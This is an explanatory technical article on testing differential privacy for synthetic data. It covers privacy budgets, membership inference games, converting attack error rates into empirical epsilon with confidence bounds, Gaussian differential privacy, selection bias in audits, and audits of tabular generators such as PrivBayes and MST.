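# Testing Differential Privacy in Practice: Membership Tests and Epsilon-Delta Budgets for Synthetic Data and Text

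## Privacy budgets and membership tests

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a randomised computation can depend on any single record in its input. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006, and statistical agencies and companies now apply it to census tables, trained models and synthetic data. Synthetic data consists of artificial records that stand in for real ones. A simple statistical model or a large neural network learns the patterns in the real records and generates new records from them. In 2021, Microsoft and the UN's International Organization for Migration released a differentially private synthetic dataset about human trafficking.

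Synthetic data can reveal real records, because a generator may memorise a rare patient or an unusual sentence and reproduce it almost unchanged. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, call the belief that synthetic data is inherently private a common and dangerous misconception. The maker of a generator can provide evidence about this risk by proving that the generator meets a privacy budget, given by two numbers called epsilon (ε) and delta (δ). Anyone can also test for the risk by running a membership inference attack, which guesses whether a given record was in the data behind a release.

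### The guarantee

A randomised algorithm M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the whole procedure that turns data into a release. D and D′ are two possible inputs that differ in one record. S is any set of possible outcomes, such as "the synthetic table contains a 93-year-old widower with this diagnosis". The probabilities come from the random noise inside M, not from uncertainty about the people in the data. The inequality holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped.

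Randomised response, an old survey technique, illustrates how ε is calculated. A respondent flips a coin. On tails she answers truthfully, and on heads she flips again and answers "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. Someone whose true answer is "yes" says "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone whose true answer is "no" says "yes" with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, about 1.1, and δ is zero.

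Smaller values of ε are stricter. At ε = 0.1, one record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of up to about 1.1; at ε = 1 the factor is about 2.7, at ε = 4 about 55, and at ε = 10 about 22,000. Ponomareva and colleagues sort budgets into tiers: strong up to 1, reasonable up to 10, and little formal protection beyond that. The middle tier reflects what practitioners can currently achieve while keeping the data useful, but the factor of 22,000 at its upper limit is hard to call protective on its own.

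Delta is a small allowance on top of the ratio, and its size matters. When neighboring datasets differ by the replacement of one record, an algorithm that picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore advise a δ below 1/n, for example 1/n^1.1, which is about 0.000003 for 100,000 records.

Differential privacy limits only what can be learned from the presence or content of any one record. A differentially private health survey may still establish that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may use that finding to draw conclusions about a smoker who never took part.

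### Neighbouring datasets

Researchers commonly make D and D′ differ in one of two ways. Add/remove forms D′ by adding one record to D or removing one. Replacement swaps one record in D for a different one, so both datasets have the same size. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), a paper on testing privacy software, recommends add/remove when the dataset's size is secret and replacement when it is public. Add/remove hides whether a person took part, while replacement hides what a known participant contributed, such as a diagnosis or a label.

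The same generator has a larger epsilon under replacement. Swapping one record for another amounts to a removal followed by an addition, so the add/remove inequality applies twice. If D⁻ is the dataset without either record, then

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D⁻) ∈ S] + δ ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + (1 + e^ε) · δ

A generator with an add/remove budget of ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 thus has a replacement budget of at most ε = 2 and δ ≈ 0.000037. This bound holds for any algorithm but is pessimistic for many. In *Beyond Membership*, Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025) recommend calculating the replacement budget directly from the algorithm, which gives a smaller figure. They also trained thousands of models, half with a chosen record and half with a substitute designed to look as different as possible to the training algorithm. The measured leakage exceeded the add/remove budget but stayed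 consistent with the replacement budget. Quoting the add/remove budget, the default in most software libraries, therefore overstates the protection of a label or an attribute.

The literature sometimes describes replacement as "twice as strong", which can be confusing. At the same epsilon, a replacement guarantee is about twice as strong as an add/remove guarantee. For the same reason, a fixed generator's replacement epsilon can be up to twice its add/remove epsilon.

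Both definitions leave open what counts as one record, which may be a table row, a document, or everything one user ever wrote. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that if a guarantee covers each account separately and one person holds two, that person's effective epsilon rises from, say, 1 to 2. They prefer budgets that cover all of a user's data, because a budget that covers one message gives much weaker protection to a secret that recurs across many of the user's messages.

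### Post-processing

Any computation on a private output keeps the guarantee, provided that it does not use the original data again. Let f be the later computation, and let T be the set of all outputs that f maps into S. Then f's result lies in S exactly when M's output lies in T. The inequality already covers T because it holds for every set of outputs.

Most private generators rely on this property. The maker fits the generator under differential privacy and then samples from it, and the sampling is post-processing. The generator's budget therefore covers the synthetic data, however many records the maker draws, and any later analysis of them. This no longer holds if some step uses the real data without being counted in the budget, for instance to look up the range of a column.

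### The membership game

To test a guarantee, researchers turn the definition into a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the generator. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro (2024), in *What do you want from theory alone?*, use this form for add/remove neighbours:

1. The attacker chooses a base dataset D⁻ and a target record x.
2. The challenger flips a fair coin. On heads the training data is D⁻ plus x; on tails it is D⁻ alone.
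3. The challenger fits the generator to that data, samples a synthetic dataset and hands it over.
4. The attacker computes a score for how strongly the output points to x, and guesses "member" if the score passes a threshold.

In the replacement version of the game, the attacker names two records, x and y, and the challenger adds x on heads and y on tails. One round proves nothing because a random guess wins half the time, so the players repeat the game with fresh noise and count the attacker's errors.

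A common score measures how close the target record x is to its nearest synthetic record, on the assumption that a generator that memorised x will produce something near it. *PEARL* (2026), a framework for evaluating private synthetic data about education, uses this score as a reproducible screening test and cautions that passing it does not prove protection against all attacks. Hafner and Sun (2024), in *Empirical Privacy Evaluations of Generative and Predictive Machine Learning Models*, describe a stronger method. The attacker trains many generators, called reference models, randomly choosing whether to include x in each one's training data, and learns which outputs reveal that x was included. This requires data from the same population and the ability to train the same kind of generator. Hafner and Sun doubt that an outsider who has only a released dataset would know how its generator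 was trained.

Their review also distinguishes attacks on a fixed record from attacks that apply one rule to many records. The second kind measures average risk, which can be low even when a few unusual people face a high risk.

### True positives, false positives and AUC

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly flags. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly flags. Suppose an attack gives four members the scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and four non-members the scores 0.7, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.55, the attacker flags two members and one non-member, so the TPR is 50% and the FPR is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 lowers the TPR to 25% and the FPR to zero.

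AUC, the area under the curve of TPR against FPR, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the probability that a random member scores above a random non-member, and random guessing gives 0.5. Here the member scores higher in eleven of the sixteen member and non-member pairs (four for the member at 0.9, three for 0.6, and two each for 0.4 and 0.3), so the AUC is 11/16, or about 0.69.

AUC can hide an attack that identifies a few members with certainty. Suppose an attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members recognises ten members with certainty and scores everyone else at random. Its AUC is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, barely above the 0.5 of random guessing, but it has exposed ten people with no false positives. *Finding Connections* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic databases with several linked tables, therefore judges attacks by their TPR at a low FPR. An attacker who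 must accept many false positives cannot reliably identify any particular person as a member.

### What the attacker can see

Attackers in step 3 of the game can differ in strength. A release-only attacker, often called "black-box" in the literature, sees the synthetic data and knows which algorithm produced it. A white-box attacker also sees the fitted generator and its internal parameters. An active white-box attacker can also interfere with training, for example by inserting artificial gradients (the signals used to update a neural network) that leave an easily detected trace. In all three cases, Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro let the attacker choose the target record and know both neighbouring datasets.

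Most outsiders can do no more than a release-only attacker, but a budget should also be tested against stronger ones. The budget usually belongs to the fitting step, and the synthetic data inherits it through post-processing, so it has to be right even if the maker publishes the generator itself. For neural networks trained with clipped and noisy gradients, the usual method, the proof also assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate state of the model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2025) explains that theorists make this assumption partly because they do not know how to prove comparable guarantees for an attacker who sees only the final model. The definition also requires the guarantee to hold for every pair of neighboring datasets, so a guarantee that fails for one odd dataset is false, however well it holds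 for typical ones.

An attacker's access can greatly change the measured privacy loss. Annamalai, Ganev and De Cristofaro tested MST, a generator of synthetic tables, at a stated ε of 4. Their white-box attack demonstrated an ε of at least 3.10, while their release-only attacks demonstrated 0.00. The release-only attacks alone would have made MST look perfectly private, without showing whether the release was harmless or the attacks were weak.

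### Why evaluations report both numbers

A budget covers every dataset and every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, but few people can picture what it means. Ponomareva and colleagues remark that a product manager or a lawyer gets little sense of the concrete risk from a statement such as "ε = 8, δ = 0.00001", but can weigh a list of attacks that failed. A coding mistake in clipping, noise or bookkeeping can also void the budget without anyone noticing. Even when the code is correct, measurable leakage can differ under the same budget, depending on the batch size, the learning rate and the number of training steps.

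An attack score measures the success of one attack against one release, and a better attack may later do more. *Collaborative Synthetic Data Generation for Knowledge Transfer in Federated Learning* (2026) reports, for its synthetic images, a formal budget with δ = 0.00001 and a membership attack with an AUC of 0.501. The paper notes that the budget already limits any attacker and includes the attack mainly for comparison with earlier methods. Reporting both is still useful because, by the arithmetic above, an AUC of 0.501 alone is compatible with an attack that identifies two members in every thousand with certainty. The budget rules this out, since with this δ an attacker who never flags a non-member can catch any given member with a probability of at most one in 100,000.

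Experts disagree about how much to rely on epsilon. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) discourages using epsilon to measure privacy unless it is close to zero, and recommends testing for membership and attribute disclosure even when the data is differentially private. This advice seems right for budgets of 8 or 10, where the formal guarantee rules out very little. But the tests should not replace the budget, because data that withstands every attack tried may still be vulnerable to another.

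Hafner and Sun add that data owners such as statistics offices need demonstrations before they trust a complicated training algorithm. They also argue, less convincingly, that private training does not account for attackers who hold auxiliary datasets. Joining a release to an outside dataset is post-processing, so the limit on what one record's presence can reveal still holds. Outside data can help an attacker learn things about a person that would be true whether or not that person's record was in the training data.

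### Three outcomes of a comparison

An audit makes a privacy budget and an attack directly comparable. The auditor runs the attack many times and converts its error rates into an empirical epsilon, a lower bound on the true epsilon at a chosen confidence level, often 95%.

Auditors call an audit tight when the epsilon it measures is close to the stated one, say 3.8 against 4. The attack has then found nearly all the leakage that the budget allows, so the proof is not needlessly pessimistic for that attacker and dataset. A substantial error in the code would probably have pushed the result over the limit, but this inference does not cover code that the experiment never ran.

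An empirical epsilon well below the budget is harder to interpret. The attack may be weak, the attacker may see less than the proof assumes, the data may be less extreme than the worst case the proof covers, or the privacy calculation may overstate the true epsilon. The number of runs also limits the result, because even a perfect attacker cannot demonstrate a large epsilon from a few dozen runs. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* says that a failed attempt to refute a guarantee assures programmers, at some confidence level, that the implementation is private. That is too generous for a loose audit, and the paper later acknowledges that an audit is of little use for finding bugs if it passes a program that leaks twice its stated budget.

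If the empirical epsilon is reliably above the stated one, the guarantee does not hold as stated. One attack on one dataset is enough to show this, because the guarantee covers every dataset and every attack. Auditors still have to allow for chance, since a 95% lower confidence bound can exceed the true value in up to one audit in twenty. They also have to find the cause, which may be a programming error, a step that read the real data outside the privacy calculation, or a mismatch of definitions. A mismatch occurs, for example, when an auditor swaps records and compares the result with an add/remove budget. In that case the code is correct, and the fix is to state the replacement budget.

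## Converting a budget into a limit on attacks, and attack results into an epsilon

The definition of differential privacy relates a privacy budget, ε and δ, to the error rates of a membership attack. We can use this relation to calculate the highest success rate any attacker can reach under a stated budget, or a lower bound on a generator's ε from an attacker's error rates.

### The most that any attacker can achieve

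Take the membership game, in which dataset D contains the target record x and D′ does not. Let S be the set of releases that lead the attacker to flag x as a member. The true-positive rate is then Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the false-positive rate is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], and the definition gives at once

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition also covers the releases on which the attacker does not flag x. These have probability 1 − FPR without x and 1 − TPR with it, so

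1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ, which rearranges to TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − FPR − δ)

Both caps hold at once, so the lower one is the effective limit. At ε = 4 and an FPR of 5%, the first cap is 273%, which rules out nothing, but the mirror inequality gives a cap of 98.3%. These limits hold whatever the attacker's computing power, method or outside knowledge. The converse also holds, so a budget is equivalent to a limit on attacks. If every attack on every pair of neighbouring datasets obeys both inequalities, the algorithm satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. This theorem is from Kairouz and colleagues, and *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) uses it as its starting point.

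The AUC cap follows when δ = 0. Plot the highest permitted TPR against FPR. The line leaves the origin with slope e^ε, turns a corner, and continues with slope e^(−ε) to the point where both rates are 1. The corner lies at TPR = p and FPR = 1 − p, with p = e^ε/(1 + e^ε). The area under the steep part is p(1 − p)/2 and the area under the shallow part is p(1 + p)/2, and they add up to p. So

AUC ≤ e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

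The same fraction caps the attacker's share of correct guesses in the coin-flip game. A positive δ raises the AUC cap to 1 − (1 − δ)²/(1 + e^ε). For δ = 0.00001, this changes only the fifth decimal place.

The table gives both caps for an add/remove budget with δ = 0. The last two columns apply when the test replaces the target record instead of removing it. The add/remove inequality then applies twice, so ε doubles.

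| Stated add/remove ε | AUC cap | TPR cap at 5% FPR | AUC cap, test replaces a record | TPR cap at 5% FPR, test replaces a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.622 | 8.2% | 0.731 | 13.6% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 13.6% | 0.881 | 36.9% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 36.9% | 0.982 | 98.3% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 98.3% | 0.9997 | 99.97% |

Up to about ε = 1, the caps give a person in the data meaningful protection. At ε = 4, they allow an attacker to recognise nearly every member while wrongly flagging one non-member in twenty. Confusing the add/remove and replacement definitions of neighbouring datasets matters most between these two budgets. For example, an AUC of 0.80 from a replacement test exceeds the add/remove cap of 0.731 at ε = 1, but it doesn't prove a violation, because the cap for a replacement test under that budget is 0.881.

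The opposite mismatch is worse, because a replacement budget treats the size of the dataset as public and so puts no limit on the success of a test that adds a record. A generator may publish the exact row count under such a budget, and an attacker who knows every other row can then detect the added record by counting. Annamalai and colleagues therefore matched the test to each generator, swapping records for PrivBayes, whose budget assumes replacement, and adding or removing them for MST.

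When δ = 0, the cap also converts an AUC into a lower bound on epsilon, ε ≥ ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), but this bound is often far too low. The earlier attack, which exposed ten members in a thousand, had an AUC of only 0.505, which gives ε ≥ 0.02. Yet that attack would be impossible under any budget with δ below 0.01. Auditors therefore estimate epsilon from the error rates at a particular threshold.

### From error counts to an empirical epsilon

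Solving the two inequalities for ε gives a lower bound from any pair of true error rates. Write α for the false-positive rate and β for the false-negative rate, the share of members that the attacker misses (1 − TPR). An auditor never knows the true rates, only the counts from a limited number of runs, and a lucky streak would inflate the result. The auditor therefore replaces each observed rate with an upper confidence bound, ᾱ or β̄, and calculates

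empirical ε = max{ ln((1 − β̄ − δ)/ᾱ), ln((1 − ᾱ − δ)/β̄), 0 }

Overstating the attacker's errors can only lower the answer, so the result errs on the side of the generator.

The usual upper bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound, which uses the binomial distribution instead of a bell-curve approximation. It is the largest true error rate that would produce a count as low as the observed one with a probability of at least 2.5%. For k errors in n runs, it equals the 97.5% point of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. Each of the two bounds fails with a probability of at most 2.5%, so both hold with at least 95% confidence. The calculation requires independent runs. When many test records share one training run, their scores are correlated, so the auditor needs a different bound.

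Suppose a generator's maker states ε = 5 and δ = 0.00001. An auditor fits the generator 1,000 times with the target record and 1,000 times without it. An attack with a threshold fixed in advance flags 300 of the runs with the record and 50 of the runs without it.

1. The observed rates are α = 5% and β = 70%.
2. The Clopper-Pearson upper bounds are ᾱ = 6.54% and β̄ = 72.83%.
3. The first expression gives ln(0.2717/0.0654) = 1.42, and the second gives 0.25.
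4. The empirical epsilon is 1.42.

Without the confidence bounds, the estimate of ε would have been ln(0.30/0.05) = 1.79. With them, the audit establishes that the generator's ε is at least 1.42, which is consistent with the stated 5 but would have refuted a claim of ε = 1.

### The ceiling set by the number of runs

Even a perfect attack cannot certify an arbitrarily large epsilon. With no errors in n runs, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound on the error rate is still 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or roughly 3.7/n, because a rare error might not have occurred yet. Using this bound for both error rates in the formula gives the highest epsilon the audit can return, which Annamalai and colleagues call the maximum auditable ε.

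| Members and non-members tested | Highest empirical ε at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2.6 |
| 100 and 100 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 and 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 10,000 and 10,000 | 7.9 |
| about 81,000 and 81,000 | 10.0 |

Ten times as many runs raise the largest epsilon an audit can report by only about 2.3. With 1,000 runs on each side, the audit returns 5.6 even for a generator that copies out its training data, so it cannot refute a stated ε of 8. A small audit that reports 2.6 may have found total leakage, so readers need the number of runs to interpret an empirical epsilon.

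The table also understates how many observations an audit needs, because its figures assume an attack that never errs. Any attack on a generator that really satisfies ε = 10 will make some errors, and Annamalai and colleagues put the number of observations needed at that level in the millions.

### Gaussian differential privacy

If the generator protects its data with Gaussian noise, the attack in the worked example was as good as any attack could be. The audit still certified an epsilon of only 1.42 out of a budget of 5, because a single (ε, δ) pair describes Gaussian noise badly.

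Suppose a generator measures one total from the data and adds noise from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Adding the target record shifts the total by at most some amount Δ. Measured in units of σ, the attacker sees one draw from a bell curve that is centred either at 0 or at μ = Δ/σ, and has to guess which. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, telling its outputs apart is at least as hard as telling apart these two curves. If Φ(z) denotes the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the caps on an attacker become

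TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ) and AUC ≤ Φ(μ/√2)

The number μ is easy to handle. Two steps with parameters μ₁ and μ₂ together satisfy √(μ₁² + μ₂²). Replacing a record can shift the total by 2Δ, so the replacement parameter is at most 2μ. A value of μ also translates exactly into (ε, δ) pairs, through

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2)

Each μ corresponds to a whole curve of (ε, δ) pairs. For example, an algorithm with μ = 1.12 satisfies ε = 5 at δ = 0.00001 and also ε = 1 at δ ≈ 0.17. The next table shows the Gaussian caps beside the general ones for common budgets at δ = 0.00001, using μ values from *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025).

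| ε at δ = 0.00001 | μ | AUC cap, Gaussian noise | AUC cap, any algorithm | TPR cap at 5% FPR, Gaussian noise | TPR cap at 5% FPR, any algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 6.6% | 8.2% |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.88 | 12.6% | 36.9% |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.98 | 23% | 98.3% |

At ε = 4, the general cap allows an attacker to identify almost all members, while Gaussian noise with the same stated budget limits the attacker to about a quarter of them.

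For an audit, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, proposed estimating μ first and converting at the end:

empirical μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − ᾱ) − Φ⁻¹(β̄)

In the worked example, μ = 1.51 − 0.61 = 0.90, which corresponds to ε = 3.9 at δ = 0.00001. The same 2,000 runs give a lower bound on ε of 1.42 when it is calculated directly and 3.9 when it is calculated through μ.

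The gap arises because the Gaussian curve for ε = 5 touches the general (ε, δ) limit only at extreme thresholds. At one, the attacker flags one non-member in four million and one member in 21,000. At the other, the attacker misses one member in four million and correctly clears one non-member in 21,000. At ordinary thresholds, even the best attack stays well inside the general limit, so direct conversion can reach 5 only if the auditor observes enough of these rare events. If the auditor knows that the noise is Gaussian, they can estimate the whole curve from common events, much as a modest sample of heights from a bell curve is enough to estimate how rare very tall people are. When Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods on a worst-case dataset, direct conversion came close to the theoretical ε only with 100 million observations, while the Gaussian method did so with 1,000.

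Annamalai and colleagues give an even lower figure for ε = 10, about 22 observations. This is the smallest sample, on each side, with which a perfect attack would return μ = 2. An attack limited to μ = 2 makes errors, so an actual audit needs more runs, though far fewer than millions. The sample size also limits how high an estimate of μ can go. Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, score canaries, artificial records that the auditor plants in the training data. With 3,000 canaries planted and 3,000 held back, the estimate cannot exceed μ = 7.17, even if the attack is flawless.

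### When the Gaussian route is not valid

An attack result is always evidence that a generator does not satisfy μ-Gaussian differential privacy for any μ below the estimate. Converting that estimate to an epsilon assumes that the generator's true limit on attackers has the Gaussian shape. The conversion is invalid for generators that add Laplace noise, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than Gaussian noise.

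Suppose the 300 and 50 flags in the worked example came from a correct generator with Laplace noise, ε = 2 and δ = 0. This is possible because ε = 2 permits a TPR of up to 36.9% at an FPR of 5%, and Laplace noise allows an attacker to reach that limit. Direct conversion gives an epsilon of 1.42, below the stated 2. The Gaussian route gives 3.9, so an auditor who used it would wrongly accuse the maker of a violation. For this reason, Annamalai and colleagues audited PrivBayes, which uses Laplace noise, by direct conversion with δ = 0, and used the Gaussian route only for MST.

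Many generators combine several kinds of steps. MST and the related generator AIM use a non-Gaussian mechanism to choose which columns to measure, then add Gaussian noise to the measurements. In *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM*, Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych (2026) fixed the choice of columns beforehand, so that only the Gaussian noise remained to audit. Private training of neural networks also complicates auditing, because each step draws a random batch of examples, which makes the limit for a single step not quite Gaussian. Nasr and colleagues handled that case with a numerical approximation of the true curve.

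Converting one privacy guarantee into another is safer than converting attack results into an epsilon, but it can greatly weaken the guarantee. Gomez and colleagues prove that every algorithm with a pure budget (δ = 0) satisfies Gaussian differential privacy with μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)). For ε = 1, μ is 1.23, and converting back at δ = 0.00001 gives ε ≈ 5.6, a much weaker guarantee than the original. A single (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ may not imply any finite μ. For example, an algorithm that publishes a random record in full with a small probability lets an attacker identify some members with no false positives. Gaussian differential privacy with a finite μ rules this out, because it caps the true positive rate at zero when the false positive rate is zero.

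### The case for reporting μ

Gomez and colleagues argue that makers of private models should publish μ instead of a single (ε, δ) pair. Their main example is a private training run for an image classifier. By the exact privacy calculation, an attacker with an FPR of 10% can reach a TPR of at most 61%. The same run's ε at δ = 0.00001, taken alone, guarantees only that the TPR is at most 99.95%.

They add that epsilons are not comparable across different deltas, and makers usually choose δ based on the dataset's size. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ has μ = 1.26, and one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ has μ = 1.31. The first is more private because its μ is lower, even though its epsilon is larger.

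Their procedure starts from the exact curve of achievable error rates, which standard accounting software can compute, and finds the smallest μ whose Gaussian limit covers the whole curve. The published μ is therefore an upper bound on leakage, whereas earlier work used large-sample approximations that could understate it. Gomez and colleagues blame these approximations for the common belief that Gaussian differential privacy holds only approximately. An optional second number, which they call regret, measures how far the Gaussian limit lies from the exact curve. When regret is below 0.01, μ overstates the attacker's best possible margin of TPR over FPR by at most two percentage points. They find that private training meets this standard when the noise multiplier is at least 2 and the run has at least 400 steps. The algorithm behind the 2020 US census tables also fits closely, with μ = 2.702.

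The argument is convincing only for generators built on Gaussian noise, which include many of the tabular and most of the neural ones. For randomised response, the regret is 0.058, and the Gaussian limit is especially loose at the low false-positive rates that matter most to an individual. Gomez and colleagues recommend that makers of such algorithms publish the tightest guarantee they have, alongside ε at a fixed δ. Auditing is a further reason to state the kind of noise as well as the budget, because an outsider who doesn't know the kind of noise can't tell which conversion is valid.

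### Frequentist and Bayesian bounds

Clopper-Pearson bounds are frequentist, so the 95% means that if many auditors repeated the whole experiment, at most one in twenty would report a lower bound above the true ε. In practice the procedure is far more cautious than that, partly because it bounds the two error rates separately. The formula then uses the upper bounds on both rates, as if the attacker had been lucky to make so few errors of both kinds at once.

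Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues instead compute a probability distribution over pairs of error rates, given the counts. They start from a Jeffreys prior, a standard choice meant to assume little about the rates, and update it with the observed errors. The probability that ε is below some value is then the total probability of the error-rate pairs that value permits. This method gives a 95% lower bound of about 1.56 on the worked counts by the direct route, compared with 1.42 from Clopper-Pearson. In a simulation with an attack that guesses right 60% of the time, they needed about 1,500 samples to estimate ε to within 0.15 with Clopper-Pearson intervals and just over 500 with the Bayesian method. In their experiments on text and image classifiers, the Bayesian method narrowed the intervals by up to 40%.

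The gain is smaller at the ceiling. For a perfect attack over 2,000 trials, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues report an epsilon of 5.6 with two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals, 5.81 with one-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals, and 6.25 with one-sided Jeffreys intervals. The one-sided intervals allow each error rate a 5% chance of failure instead of 2.5%. Annamalai and colleagues calculated that Bayesian intervals would have raised the ceiling of their own audits, which used 2,000 test runs, by only 0.51.

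The Bayesian 95% instead expresses a degree of belief given the prior. It does not guarantee that the procedure, if repeated, would be wrong at most one time in twenty. Nasr and colleagues raise this objection and add that the method relies on a numerical approximation whose effect on the bound is unclear. Ganev and colleagues use a Bayesian bound for μ and state the same reservation. A Bayesian bound is a sensible way to estimate how much a generator leaks. The frequentist bound is better for showing that a maker's guarantee is false, because the maker can fairly ask how often the test flags sound code.

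### Picking the best threshold or attack afterwards

All of these calculations assume that the auditor fixed the threshold before looking at the test scores. Many auditors instead try every threshold and report the largest epsilon. Some thresholds give a larger epsilon by chance, so the reported value is likely to be inflated.

Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, measured the effect of choosing the threshold after seeing the attack results. They used simulated Gaussian noise, where the true μ is known and the attack is optimal, and ran 10,000 audits for each setting at 95% confidence. With a threshold fixed in advance, the reported bound exceeded the true value in fewer than 0.3% of audits, which confirms that Clopper-Pearson is cautious. With the best threshold picked afterwards and μ = 2, it did so in 1.8% of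 audits with 100 samples per side, 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000. The error rate rose with sample size, probably because a larger sample offers more thresholds to choose from. An auditor with 10,000 samples per side could thus wrongly conclude that a correct generator breaks its privacy guarantee almost one time in five, while reporting a 5% risk of error.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledged that bounds obtained in this way are "technically not valid", but followed the practice because it had become common. They also pointed out that with Gaussian noise every threshold gives the same μ in an infinite sample. The bias, however, comes from random variation in a finite sample. Their observation supports fixing a threshold beforehand, since with Gaussian noise an auditor loses little by doing so.

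Dorseuil and colleagues recommend four ways to choose a threshold without this bias.

- The auditor can pick the threshold on one part of the runs and count errors only on the rest. Annamalai and colleagues did this with 2,000 runs for the threshold and another 2,000 for the errors.
- The auditor can list m thresholds in advance and divide the permitted chance of failure by m. With 20 thresholds, the worked example falls from 1.42 to about 1.24.
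- The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a margin of error that holds for all thresholds at once. With 1,000 runs per side the margin is 4.3 percentage points everywhere, which is tolerable at an FPR of 30% and useless at 0.1%. The worked example drops to about 1.02.
- The auditor can split the runs into five parts, choose a threshold on each part in turn, test it on the other four at a stricter confidence level, and report the largest of the five bounds.

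They suggest the five-part method as a default, because it came first or second in every experiment.

Dorseuil and colleagues then reproduced several published audits of private model training and recalculated their bounds. The valid bounds were between 5% and 93% lower than those from the best-threshold method. In their reproduction of the white-box audit by Nasr and colleagues, the average empirical ε fell from 0.54 to 0.04 at a stated ε of 1, from 3.11 to 1.84 at 4, and from 6.83 to 5.38 at 8. At ε = 4, that is a drop from 78% of the stated budget to 46%. Part of the drop occurs because the corrected methods are conservative. In the simulations, they overshot the true value far less often than the permitted 5%. The lower figures therefore show how much of the claim the runs can support at 95% confidence, not that the attacks were weaker than reported. The correction does not always lower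 the bounds. An older audit by Jagielski and colleagues had set its threshold on separate data, and switching it to the five-part method raised its bounds by up to 40%.

The same bias arises when an auditor tries many attacks, target records or random seeds and publishes the most alarming result. If each of twenty independent audits had a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a correct generator, the chance that at least one would do so is 64%. The remedy is again to pick the attack and the target on some runs and measure the leakage on fresh ones. Mitchell and colleagues take the largest μ over all thresholds that leave at least 30 canaries on each side, and compute an interval by resampling the scores. That is a reasonable way to compare the leakage of different models, but it does not certify a minimum leakage for any of them. The auditor also has to choose among the valid methods before seeing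 the scores, because computing all four bounds and reporting the highest introduces the same selection bias.

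## Worst-case audits of private tabular data generators

Many tabular data generators run in seconds, so an auditor can run them thousands of times. Annamalai and colleagues fitted one version of the PrivBayes generator 10,000 times in 35 minutes on a 32-core server. MST, the slowest generator whose running time they give, needed more than 14 hours for the same number. These speeds make it practical to test the worst case, in which the attacker knows nearly everything and the dataset is built to leak as much as the privacy proof allows. What the attacker looks for depends on where the generator adds noise.

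### How the generators work

The generators PrivBayes, MST and AIM all summarise the data in marginals, which are tables of counts over a few columns, such as the number of men and women in and out of the labour force. Adding one person raises exactly one cell by one, however many cells the table has, so a generator can publish the whole table with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ and a privacy parameter of μ = 1/σ. Replacing a person lowers one cell and raises another, which moves the table by a distance of √2, so μ rises to √2/σ. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) describe the generators' shared template in *AIM*: select some marginals, measure them with noise, and generate records that fit the noisy measurements. Only the first two steps read the real data.

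*Winning the NIST Contest* (McKenna, Miklau and Sheldon, 2021) illustrates the last two steps with 1,000 records from the 1940 US census and noise of σ = 50. The true number of women in the labour force was 23, and the noisy count was −21. Two overlapping tables gave 443 and 458 for the number of people outside the labour force, when the true number was 347. Private-PGM, a program that finds the distribution that best explains all the noisy tables together, replaced the −21 with zero and estimated 437 people outside the labour force. This repair is post-processing, so it does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but it also obscures the noisy counts that an attacker would want to see.

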